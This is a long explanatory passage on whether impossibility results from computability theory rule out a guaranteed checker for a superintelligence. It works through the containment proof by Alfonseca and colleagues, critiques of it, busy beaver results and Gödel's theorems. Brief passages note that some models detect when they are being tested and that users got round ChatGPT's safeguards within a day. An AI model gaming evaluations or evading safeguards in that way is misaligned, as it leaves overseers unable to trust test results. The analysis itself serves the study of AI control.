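# Can a computer guarantee control of a superintelligence that learns? The impossibility proofs and their limits

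## What would it mean for a computer to guarantee control?

The AI control problem is how people can stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves and still benefit from them. It is hardest for a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Some computer scientists argue that one kind of control is mathematically impossible, in which a program checks every decision the superintelligence makes and never errs. Their arguments borrow from computability theory, a branch of mathematics founded in the 1930s that studies what programs can and cannot work out.

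A superintelligence that runs a city's water supply might propose an action every few minutes, such as opening a valve, changing the chlorine dose, or installing new software at a pumping station. A checker sits between the superintelligence and the pumps. It is a program that examines another program or a proposed action and classifies it as safe or unsafe. A correction system combines the checker with a mechanism that blocks or replaces whatever the checker classifies as unsafe. It has to let safe proposals through and stop harmful ones.

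The chlorine dose is easy to check because the checker only compares a number with a limit. The new software is harder to check because its effect depends on everything it will do once it runs, perhaps for years. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a gatekeeper reads the code of small programs and enforces rules as plain as "never open the safe". Even to enforce that rule, the gatekeeper must determine whether a program that has kept the safe closed so far will ever open it.

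### Four tasks under one word

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related problems. These definitions don't all describe the same task, and the word "control" is used for at least four different tasks.

Prediction means working out in advance what the machine will do. Verification means establishing, before a program runs, that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe. Correction means monitoring each action while the system runs and intervening when needed. Shaping the machine's goals, usually called alignment, means building it to choose the actions people would want.

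Predicting a system's behavior, verifying it and correcting it are different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot prevent them. A programmer can verify that a chess program makes only legal moves without being able to predict any of those moves. A fuse corrects a dangerous current without predicting it. Whether something like a fuse could work for a superintelligence is a separate question from whether anyone could verify the machine.

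Writers differ on what counts as control. Bostrom's scheme, reproduced in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), includes both capability control, such as confinement and automatic shutdown triggers, and motivation selection, such as programming ethical principles into the machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reserves "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and lists verification and alignment separately. The position paper *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which shapes a system's default behaviour, from controllability, which is whether the system stays subject to explicit authority when the default turns out to be bad.

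Control can also mean different kinds of obedience. Yampolskiy distinguishes explicit control, in which a self-driving car simply follows an order to stop, from looser kinds in which the car also uses common sense or guesses what the passenger intends. At the far end of the range, the car acts without waiting for orders. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as a failure in the middle of that range, because both ends have serious problems. These distinctions don't affect the mathematics below, which is mainly about verification. The mathematics is also relevant to correction because the usual correction system includes a checker.

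### Programs, and a machine that runs them all

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow without further judgement. Turing (1936) defined this idea exactly in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a finite list of internal states. At each step it reads one square. The symbol and the current state determine what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next.

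One of Turing's example machines has four states. In the first, the machine prints 0 and moves right. In the second, it only moves right. In the third, it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first state. It prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, leaving a blank square after each digit for rough work.

A machine's table of rules is a finite text, so it can be written as a number. Turing's coding turns the four-state machine into a 47-digit number. A program can therefore be the input to another program. A universal machine takes the description of any Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop is a universal machine, so it can run new software without being rewired.

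Turing also argued that these machines can do anything a human clerk can do by following rules with pencil and paper. The broader assumption that they can compute anything computable is called the Church–Turing thesis. If it holds, any limit on Turing machines also applies to every checker that is a program, however fast its hardware and even if a superintelligence wrote it.

### What a program can settle

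A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. That time can be any finite length, even a billion years. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable, since a program can try dividing it by every smaller number above 1. "Is this program more than a thousand lines long?" is also decidable.

Other questions are only confirmable: a program can establish every "yes" in finite time, but may run for ever when the answer is "no". Textbooks call such questions "recursively enumerable". One example is "will this program ever open the safe?", which we can investigate by running the program and watching. If the safe opens at step 5,000, that number is a certificate, which anyone can check by running 5,000 steps. If the safe hasn't opened by then, it may still open later. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm that is conclusive when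 it rings but doesn't rule out a fire when it is silent.

If every "yes" answer and every "no" answer to a question can be confirmed, the question is decidable, because a computer can alternate between steps of the two confirming programs until one finishes. So if all the "yes" answers can be confirmed but the question is undecidable, no procedure can confirm all the "no" answers. This is a problem for a safety checker because "safe" tends to be a "no" answer, such as "no, this program will never open the safe."

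### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. The answer is often obvious. A program that prints 1 and ends will stop, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself will not. It is harder to tell for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. That program stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and Pérez-Acle still listed the conjecture as open in November 2026. In *On Turing machines*, Paulson (2022) makes the same point with Fermat's last theorem, which would have been trivial to resolve with a program that decided halting.

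That makes such a program sound too good to be true, which is not yet a proof. The standard proof takes a few lines, here following Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

1. Suppose a program H decides halting. For any program p and input x, H finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt".
2. Build a new program q that contains H. Given the text of a program p, q uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", q enters an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", q stops at once.
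3. Run q on its own text. By construction, q halts on q exactly if H outputs "does not halt" for that case. Since H is always correct, q halts on q exactly if q does not halt on q. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

The argument also shows how to construct, for any proposed halting checker, a specific program on which that checker is wrong or never finishes. An engineer can patch the checker for that one program, but the same method then produces another program on which the patched checker fails.

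The proof rules out a single program that correctly decides whether every program halts. It does not identify a program whose halting nobody could ever determine. For any single program and input, a program that gives the correct answer trivially exists, since either the one that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "does not halt" must be right. The difficulty is knowing which one. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer adds in *Soundness and Completeness* that working termination analysers give reliable answers for very large classes of real programs, particularly when programmers supply hints.

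The result is usually named after Turing, which is somewhat generous. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper, whose machines are meant to run forever. Turing proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0, a problem equally as hard as the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the argument about stopping in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Turing's version is arguably more natural for questions of safety, because replacing "print 0" with "open the safe" turns it into the gatekeeper's question.

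### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result about stopping to almost every property of the functions that programs compute. These functions may be partial, because a program may run for ever on some inputs and give no output. Rice proved that if some programs' functions have a property and others' lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether its function has that property. In symbols, let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, and let P be a set of computable partial functions that is not empty and does not contain all of them. Then the set of numbers x for which φₓ belongs to P is undecidable.

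The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program outputs the square of its input. To test whether program a halts on input i, one could write a program t that takes a number n, runs a on i, ignores the result, and then outputs n². If a halts on i, t computes squares. If a does not halt on i, t never outputs anything. Applying the checker to the text of t would therefore decide whether a halts on i, which no program can do for every a and i. The same construction works for any property that a program with no output lacks. If a program with no output has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

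The theorem covers what programs compute, but not how they are written or how long they run, and retellings often omit these two limits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of the property "has at most 100 states", which a program can check by counting. Similarly, running a program on input 0 for a thousand steps shows whether it finishes within that limit. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore state the theorem too broadly when they apply it to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine.

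The theorem also applies only to checkers that must be right about all programs. A checker might still be right about every program in a narrower class, or about one particular program. Yampolskiy, who is deeply pessimistic about control, grants that a fixed noughts-and-crosses program can be verified from its source code. Many programming languages use type checkers that read the source code and accept only programs written in a restricted form, so they also reject some harmless programs.

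### Missed dangers and false alarms

A checker is sound if it never passes anything unsafe, and complete if it passes everything safe. A type checker gives up completeness to keep soundness. Meyer illustrates the two terms with a bank that screens card payments for fraud. The screening is unsound if it lets a fraudulent payment through, and incomplete if it declines an honest traveller's hotel bill. Which term applies to which error depends on what someone has decided counts as a violation. For the traveller, who needs the card to pay, declining the hotel bill is the violation, so that error makes the system unsound and letting fraud through makes it incomplete.

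A checker can be trivially sound by rejecting every program, or trivially complete by accepting every program. But Rice's theorem shows that, for any property within its scope, no checker that always finishes is both sound and complete over all programs. A designer therefore has to tolerate missed dangers, false alarms or cases with no verdict, or restrict which programs the checker considers.

Meyer advises protecting soundness, since a missed error usually does more damage than a false alarm, but monitoring how many false alarms result. Precision measures this as the share of rejections that were correct. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals at the waterworks are harmful, and that a checker rejects 60, including all 10 harmful ones. It let no harmful proposal through, but its precision is one in six. By Meyer's account that is far too low, because people give up on a tool that raises many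 false alarms, and only one that comes very close to completeness has a chance of adoption. Blocking actions can also cause harm. A correction system that blocks every action leaves the city without water, so "do nothing" is a safe default only where the specification makes it one.

### A guarantee and good evidence

A guarantee covers every case within its terms, including those nobody has tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the strongest form as a formal proof that a system will meet its specification for all inputs. The proof is relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment used to compute the effects of actions. A weaker guarantee is a proved upper limit on the probability that the system violates its specification.

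Testing yields an estimate rather than a guarantee. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided road conditions stay the same. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars, which would invalidate the estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Some recent models can detect when they are being tested, which, as Casper and colleagues note, makes the test results less trustworthy.

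The Goldbach program shows why passing tests does not guarantee safety. Pérez-Acle rewrote it to open the safe if it finds a counterexample, then ran tests of up to a million steps, all of which it passed. A longer test would add some evidence, but only a proof of the conjecture could guarantee that the program never opens the safe.

Good evidence is often enough to act on, and it is almost all we have for today's leading AI systems, because Casper and colleagues judge that formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how those systems behave. A guarantee is also only as good as its specification and its world model. If the model of the waterworks omits a corroded pipe, even a flawless proof that no valve setting will cause a flood does not rule out a flood from that pipe.

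Impossibility proofs also depend on their assumptions. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on two uses of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." The halting problem and Rice's theorem give impossibility results in the first sense. These results apply to the control of a superintelligence only if the axioms describe the machine, its checker and the harm in question.

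## How does the impossibility proof work?

Alfonseca and colleagues made the best-known argument that applies the halting problem to superintelligence, published as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in January 2021. They model a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. At the waterworks, D would include the tank levels and sensor readings, and running R on D might end with an order to open a valve.

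The argument concerns two functions. Harm(R, D) outputs TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) is a correction system that uses Harm to block harmful runs and allow the rest. Harm must finish and give the right answer for every program and input, so it must be both sound and complete. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that engineers could write down a perfectly reliable control strategy in a precise programming language, so the difficulty they find doesn't come from vagueness about what counts as harm.

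### A program that does harm if another program stops

The proof needs one more program, HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I for T. HaltHarm runs T on I. If that run ends, HaltHarm carries out HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. At the waterworks, HarmHumans might raise the chlorine to a poisonous dose.

Suppose T counts down from a given number and stops at zero, and I is 3. HaltHarm counts 3, 2, 1, 0, and the chlorine rises once the count ends. If T instead counts up from 3 and stops only if it reaches zero, HaltHarm counts 3, 4, 5 and so on forever, and the chlorine never rises. A correct harm checker must output TRUE for the countdown and FALSE for the upward count, so in both cases we also learn from its output whether T halts.

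These programs are simple enough to judge without a checker, but Harm must also be right when T is the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Harm's output would then settle the conjecture. The general proof follows.

1. Suppose that Harm finishes with the correct output for every program R and every input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). Nobody has to run HaltHarm, so nobody comes to harm.
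3. If Harm outputs TRUE, HaltHarm would do harm, so T halts on I. If Harm outputs FALSE, HaltHarm would do no harm, so T does not halt on I.
4. Harm therefore decides the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

This is Theorem 1 of the paper: the harming problem is undecidable.

### Which steps carry the proof

The proof depends mostly on step 3, which requires that harm occurs exactly when T halts. Running T must therefore be harmless in itself. Alfonseca and colleagues ensure this by treating T as a Turing machine with no connection to the outside world. If T could affect the pumps while it ran, an output of TRUE would no longer show that T halts. HaltHarm must also have some harmful operation to perform, but it doesn't matter which one. If HaltHarm rang a bell instead, the same four steps would prove that no program can always tell whether the bell will ring.

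The proof also relies on Harm being right about a great many inputs to a single program, HaltHarm, which is only two instructions long. So no checker can give the right answer for every input even to this one program. But for any one choice of T and I, the proof doesn't rule out a right answer, as the two counting programs show.

The proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. HaltHarm doesn't learn or plan, and Theorem 1 applies just as well to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of absolute safety, and cannot prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war. People are confident enough to use their phones anyway, but Alfonseca and colleagues think it is not obvious that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

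A separate premise, Assumption 2, links the proof to superintelligence. Under this assumption, the machine's program can simulate a universal machine, its possible inputs include everything a universal machine can run, and its programming language contains the operation HarmHumans. By Corollary 3, the containment problem is then incomputable, meaning that no program can do what Control is supposed to do.

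Part of this inference is sound, because a program that computed Control would also decide whether each run was harmful, which Theorem 1 rules out. The inference is weaker where it moves from what a machine can do to what it would do. A program could simulate any T on any I, print the result and never use HarmHumans, even though its language contains that operation. This program would meet every condition in Assumption 2, yet a checker that always outputs FALSE would be right about it for every input. To make one particular superintelligence uncheckable, Assumption 2 would have to add that some inputs make the machine behave as HaltHarm does. Alfonseca and colleagues explain the corollary more modestly, as the claim that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem, which leaves open whether someone could check a particular system.

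The definition of Control is also demanding, since Control must decide before a run starts whether to allow it, and must allow every harmless run. A Faraday cage that cut the machine off completely might prevent harm, but it would not count as Control because it would also block useful actions. The journal version adds that approximate checkers might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero.

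### A checker does not have to simulate

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a harm checker has to simulate the program it examines, and must do so in isolation so that the checking itself causes no harm. In their abstract, they call such simulation theoretically impossible. The proof of Theorem 1 uses neither claim. It relies only on what Harm outputs, so it would work equally well if Harm read the program's text or searched for a mathematical proof.

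A checker does not always have to simulate a program. A program with no loops, no jumps and no calls to itself goes through its instructions once and stops, and a checker can tell this by reading the text. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a similar test for Pascal programs. Such tests cannot cover every program, but they are correct where they apply. Likewise, a program with no instruction that reaches the pumps cannot change the chlorine dose, however long it runs.

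Simulation is a poor way to show that a program is harmless. The program that counts up from 3 will never reach zero, but running it can't prove that, no matter how long it runs. The proof is that the number starts above zero, and adding 1 to a number above zero gives another number above zero. If a property holds at the start and every step preserves it, then it always holds. Such a property is called an invariant.

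*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a much harder example, a Turing machine with 744 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and the AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, in 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. We now know that this machine will run for ever, which simulation could never have shown, so HaltHarm would do no harm if T were this machine.

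A universal machine can simulate any program step by step, but nobody can guarantee that simulating a harmless program will ever produce a verdict.

### Would we recognise a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from Rice's theorem that no program can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, so we may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

Whether Rice's theorem applies to superintelligence depends on the definition. If superintelligence means giving certain outputs for certain inputs, it is a property of the function a program computes, and no checker can recognise it in every program. But Bostrom's definition compares the machine with the best human brains, and a machine that took a billion years for each reply would hardly outperform them. Rice's theorem doesn't cover speed, and an examiner could run a program for an hour to see whether it correctly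 answers a fixed list of questions in that time. People can also notice that a particular machine outperforms every expert without having a method for classifying all possible programs. Rice's theorem therefore gives only weak support to the idea that a superintelligence could arrive unrecognised. A machine might go unrecognised by hiding its abilities, but that would be a problem of deception, not computability.

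### The busy beaver comparison

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Among all Turing machines with n states and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most nonblank symbols on the tape. A related number, S(n), is the most steps any of these machines takes before it stops.

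No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, anyone could decide whether an n-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop.

When the journal paper appeared, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with up to four states. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the five-state record holder in 1989. It took 47,176,870 steps and left 4,098 symbols. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. These machines are tiny compared with any AI system, and Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be even harder to check.

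Blanchard and colleagues, working as an online collaboration, have since proved that S(5) is exactly 47,176,870 and that no five-state machine leaves more than 4,098 symbols. Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever settle the five-state case. The new proof, which the proof assistant Coq has checked, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

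The collaboration could not write one program to decide every machine, so it wrote many "deciders", each of which handles a large family of machines. Nearly all of them search for an invariant, a set of configurations that includes every configuration the machine can reach, contains none in which it stops, and has no step leading out of it. None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating loop, too many for anyone to have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

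As a result, a program can now determine without error whether any five-state machine that starts on a blank tape will halt. It runs the machine for 47,176,870 steps, which is easy on a modern computer, and checks whether it has stopped. If HaltHarm received only these machines as T, a program could compute Harm without error. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns all possible inputs. The journal version had already noted that a program can decide the busy beaver question for any given n, although the program's complexity must grow without limit as n increases.

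Six states are already much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the case as unsolved in November 2026. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly changes it, multiplying an even number by 3/2 and replacing an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The machine halts only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that the chance of this is about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵, but nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts.

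Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, the axioms cannot prove that it never halts. In that case, a program that runs HarmHumans only when this machine halts is harmless, but the standard axioms cannot prove it harmless. A stronger set of axioms could. Theorem 1 alone does not provide such an example, because it concerns checkers for all cases, not whether any one case can be proved.

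This makes the busy beaver comparison less persuasive as an argument that larger programs are harder to check. Antihydra has only six states, and no one has yet proved whether it stops, while a checker can easily prove that a million-line program without loops, jumps or self-calls will stop. A superintelligence might well be harder to check than any busy beaver, but that would depend on how people built it and what they needed to prove about it.

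### Related proofs about machine ethics

Other researchers had already applied similar mathematics to the conduct of machines. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility results. One is Charlesworth's 2006 proof that a system cannot fully comprehend itself, where comprehending a system means being able to produce correct proofs about it. The survey also lists work by Reynolds (2005) and Brundage (2014) on building up ethics from the interactions of many agents, where the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability.

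The closest forerunner, which the survey omits, is the 2014 paper by Englert and colleagues. They describe an engineer with a criminal past who delivers a new switching device to a railway junction and hands over its source code. A robot must decide whether to release her and let her install the device, which it should do only if the software will never send a trolley onto a track where people are working. No program can make this decision correctly in every case, so a robot that requires certainty may detain an innocent engineer for ever.

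HaltHarm may run forever, but Englert and colleagues show that checking safety on every input is impossible in general even for software that always finishes quickly. They build a program that receives an input n symbols long, simulates another program T for n steps, and throws the switch if T has halted by then. Every run is short, but the program throws the switch on some input if and only if T eventually halts. Deciding whether the program is safe on all inputs would therefore again solve the halting problem.

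The survey also lists a proof by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, though it dates from April 2021, three months after the journal version of the containment paper. Their example is a robot that never stops working. In each cycle it senses its surroundings, plans and acts lawfully, while running 100 more steps of some Turing machine in the background. If the machine ever halts, the robot switches to a program that breaks the law. An observer who could always tell whether such a robot will stay lawful could decide the halting problem. The robot needs unlimited memory for this proof, because the background computation may need more and more space. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give a separate argument, under further assumptions, for robots with limited memory.

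The robot is more realistic than HaltHarm in one respect, since it can do useful work for years before anything goes wrong. Engineers can design such a robot to choose an action in finite time in every cycle, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume, even if nobody can tell whether all its future choices will be good. This undercuts a later argument in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, and that the halting problem prevents anyone from being certain an artificial agent always will.

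Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from these theorems. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification as useless for superintelligence because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. Englert and colleagues recommend making formal verification compulsory for intelligent machines in general. The manufacturer would have to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This avoids the undecidable task because the regulator could reject any product without a valid proof and would not need a method that works for every program. Englert and colleagues, who oppose lethal autonomous weapons altogether, also worry that governments might misuse their result by excusing a machine's war crime as a provably unavoidable error.

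### How the press reported the theorem

The theorem covers only a program that must judge every run in advance, never make a mistake and always finish. The Max Planck Society's press release about the journal paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, makes the much broader claim that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". It does describe a containment algorithm that simulates the AI and halts it if its behaviour looks harmful, but the headline and opening paragraphs extend the result to every kind of control.

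The press release also quotes co-author Iyad Rahwan, who suggests that an algorithm that commands an AI not to destroy the world might accidentally halt itself. Nothing like that happens in the proof. Rahwan is more accurate when he adds that people might not know whether the algorithm was still analysing the threat. A checker that relies on simulation can leave its users waiting without knowing whether it will ever reach a verdict.

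The proof's contradiction is the one in step 4, where a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. The technology news site Motherboard had earlier described a different paradox in its coverage of the preprint, saying that containing a superintelligent AI requires simulating it, but the AI already simulates everything else. Motherboard reported that such an AI would be impossible to contain, but cautioned that the result was only theory and pointed out that people might still make an algorithm behave well even if no other algorithm can predict it.

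Alfonseca was less hopeful, and told Motherboard that if superintelligent AI were possible, it would not be feasible to ensure that it never harmed humans. That may be true, but Theorem 1 proves only that no checker is right about every program and input, not that nobody could keep such a system safe.

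## Does the proof apply to the particular system someone builds?

People who build a superintelligence will need to check only the program they have built, not every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge raised this objection in February 2021, a month after the containment paper appeared in a journal.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can accurately predict what every piece of code will do. But engineers routinely predict some of what a specific program will do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to judge, and researchers have formally verified much larger software, including an operating system. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

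Engineers have an advantage over mathematicians trying to prove a conjecture, because an engineer who can't prove that a program is safe can rewrite the program until they can. CSER recommends writing code that is transparent and easy to verify from the start. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that someone could build a provably aligned AI even though no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and it proposes designs that always halt.

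Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable. But they think restricted kinds of program cannot help with superintelligence, which would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They argue that problems such as epidemics and climate change require a system this general. Using a Turing-complete language is a poor reason for pessimism, because anyone can write the "I am not dangerous" program in one. The range of inputs is a more serious difficulty, because a proof of safety would have to cover every situation the system might meet.

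### What a proof about one program requires

Undecidability applies only to questions with infinitely many cases, so it makes little sense to ask whether one program's safety is undecidable. An engineer needs a reason to believe that the program is safe or unsafe, and the most reliable reason is a proof. It is more useful, then, to ask whether either answer can be proved in a given theory.

A theory consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. The usual one in mathematics is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. A formal proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so a program can check any proof and list all proofs one after another. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true.

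Suppose a program takes no input and might open a safe. If it ever does, a record of the run up to that step is a proof, so a theory that can describe programs can prove every dangerous program dangerous. But no sound theory can prove every harmless program harmless. If one could, we could decide whether any given program ever opens the safe by simulating it while searching the list of proofs, until either the simulated safe opened or a proof of safety turned up. No method can decide this for every program. This limit on what a theory can prove is a version of the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

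Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program, q, for any sound checker. The program q searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) If the checker ever certified q, q would open the safe, and the checker would have passed a dangerous program. A sound checker never does that, so q searches forever and the safe stays closed. However long the checker is, q is only a constant number of bits longer.

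We have just proved that q is safe, but only by assuming that the checker is sound. A stronger checker that assumes the first checker is sound could certify q, but the same recipe would produce a new program that the stronger checker could not certify. Every sound checker misses some safe program, but this does not show that they all miss the same one.

### The Goldbach program and the contradiction program

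CSER claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Two short programs are the best evidence against this claim.

The Goldbach program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and raises the chlorine at the waterworks to a poisonous dose if it finds one. A beginner could write it in a few lines, and it is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle notes that there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. *6 powers of 2 in the Linnik–Goldbach problem* (2026) proves that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes and at most six powers of 2. This is close to the conjecture but does not prove the program harmless, because the program looks for sums of two primes alone.

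If the conjecture is false, ZF can prove it false with a counterexample. If it is true, ZF might or might not be able to prove it. So if mathematicians showed that ZF can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, they would also have shown that it is true and the program harmless.

Our knowledge of such a program can change while the program stays the same. In 2016, Adam Yedidia, a student at MIT, built a Turing machine with 4,888 states that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and another with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. His supervisor, Scott Aaronson, announced them in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 showed that the larger machine never halts, but we still don't know whether the smaller one halts. Two organisations that support the proof checker Lean and its mathematical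 library endorsed the proof a day after its announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The contradiction program lists every proof in ZF and does harm if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It is harmless if and only if ZF is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the smallest known Turing machine that can run this search. The record fell from 748 states in May 2016 to 432 in August 2025, and to 215 on 21 October 2026, after a burst of work that used ChatGPT and Claude.

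If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the contradiction program is harmless. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which a version of Pérez-Acle's program q helps to explain. This version searches ZF's proofs for one that concludes "q never does harm", and does harm if it finds one.

1. Suppose ZF proves that q never does harm. Then q finds the proof and does harm, and a record of its run is a ZF proof that it does harm. ZF would then contradict itself.
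2. So if ZF is consistent, it has no proof that q is harmless, and q searches for ever without doing harm.
3. ZF is strong enough to prove step 2 itself, that is, to prove "if ZF is consistent, q is harmless".
4. If ZF could also prove "ZF is consistent", it could combine the two and prove that q is harmless. By step 1, a consistent ZF cannot do that, so a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

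Engineers have less reason to worry about this than it might seem. Anyone who trusts a ZF proof that a controller never does harm already assumes that ZF is consistent, because contradictory axioms prove every statement, including false ones. Consistency is also enough to justify that trust. If ZF is consistent and proves that a program never does harm, then the program never does, because the record of a harmful run would yield a ZF proof of the opposite. A regulator who accepts safety proofs in ZF therefore has equally good grounds for believing that the contradiction program is harmless.

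The regulator could add the consistency of ZF as an axiom, and the enlarged theory would certify the program. But the enlarged theory would have its own contradiction program, as would any consistent theory that replaced it. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 493-state contradiction program for set theory with an added axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

The Goldbach program is a more practical worry, because nobody knows whether it is harmless. But its safety is uncertain only because its programmer made a poisonous dose depend on the result of a search that may never end. If the program printed the counterexample instead, its safety would not depend on Goldbach's conjecture. An engineer doesn't need to know whether a search will end if the program does nothing harmful during or after the search.

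These two programs are counterexamples to the idea that engineers can certify any safe program by examining it closely enough. They don't show that a useful superintelligence would have to contain anything like them. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that such obstacles are adversarial rather than typical. This is only modest evidence about AI, since random programs have little in common with designed or trained systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about alignment in general, but describes the limits on verification as worst-case results, so restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

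### Does complexity make safety unprovable?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that a fixed verifier must fail even on individual decisions once they are complex enough. A record x contains an input, the system's output and a policy. At the waterworks, these might be the sensor readings, a chlorine dose and a limit on the dose. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy.

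The Kolmogorov complexity of the record x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

Hasan's theorem applies to any sound theory, T, whose proofs a program can list and that can express statements of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". When n is large enough, T cannot prove any of these statements. The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

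1. Suppose T proves statements of this form for arbitrarily large n.
2. For any such n, write a program that lists the proofs of T until it finds one for a statement of this form, then outputs the x in that statement.
3. Apart from the number n, the text of this program is always the same, so its length is at most a constant plus a multiple of log n.
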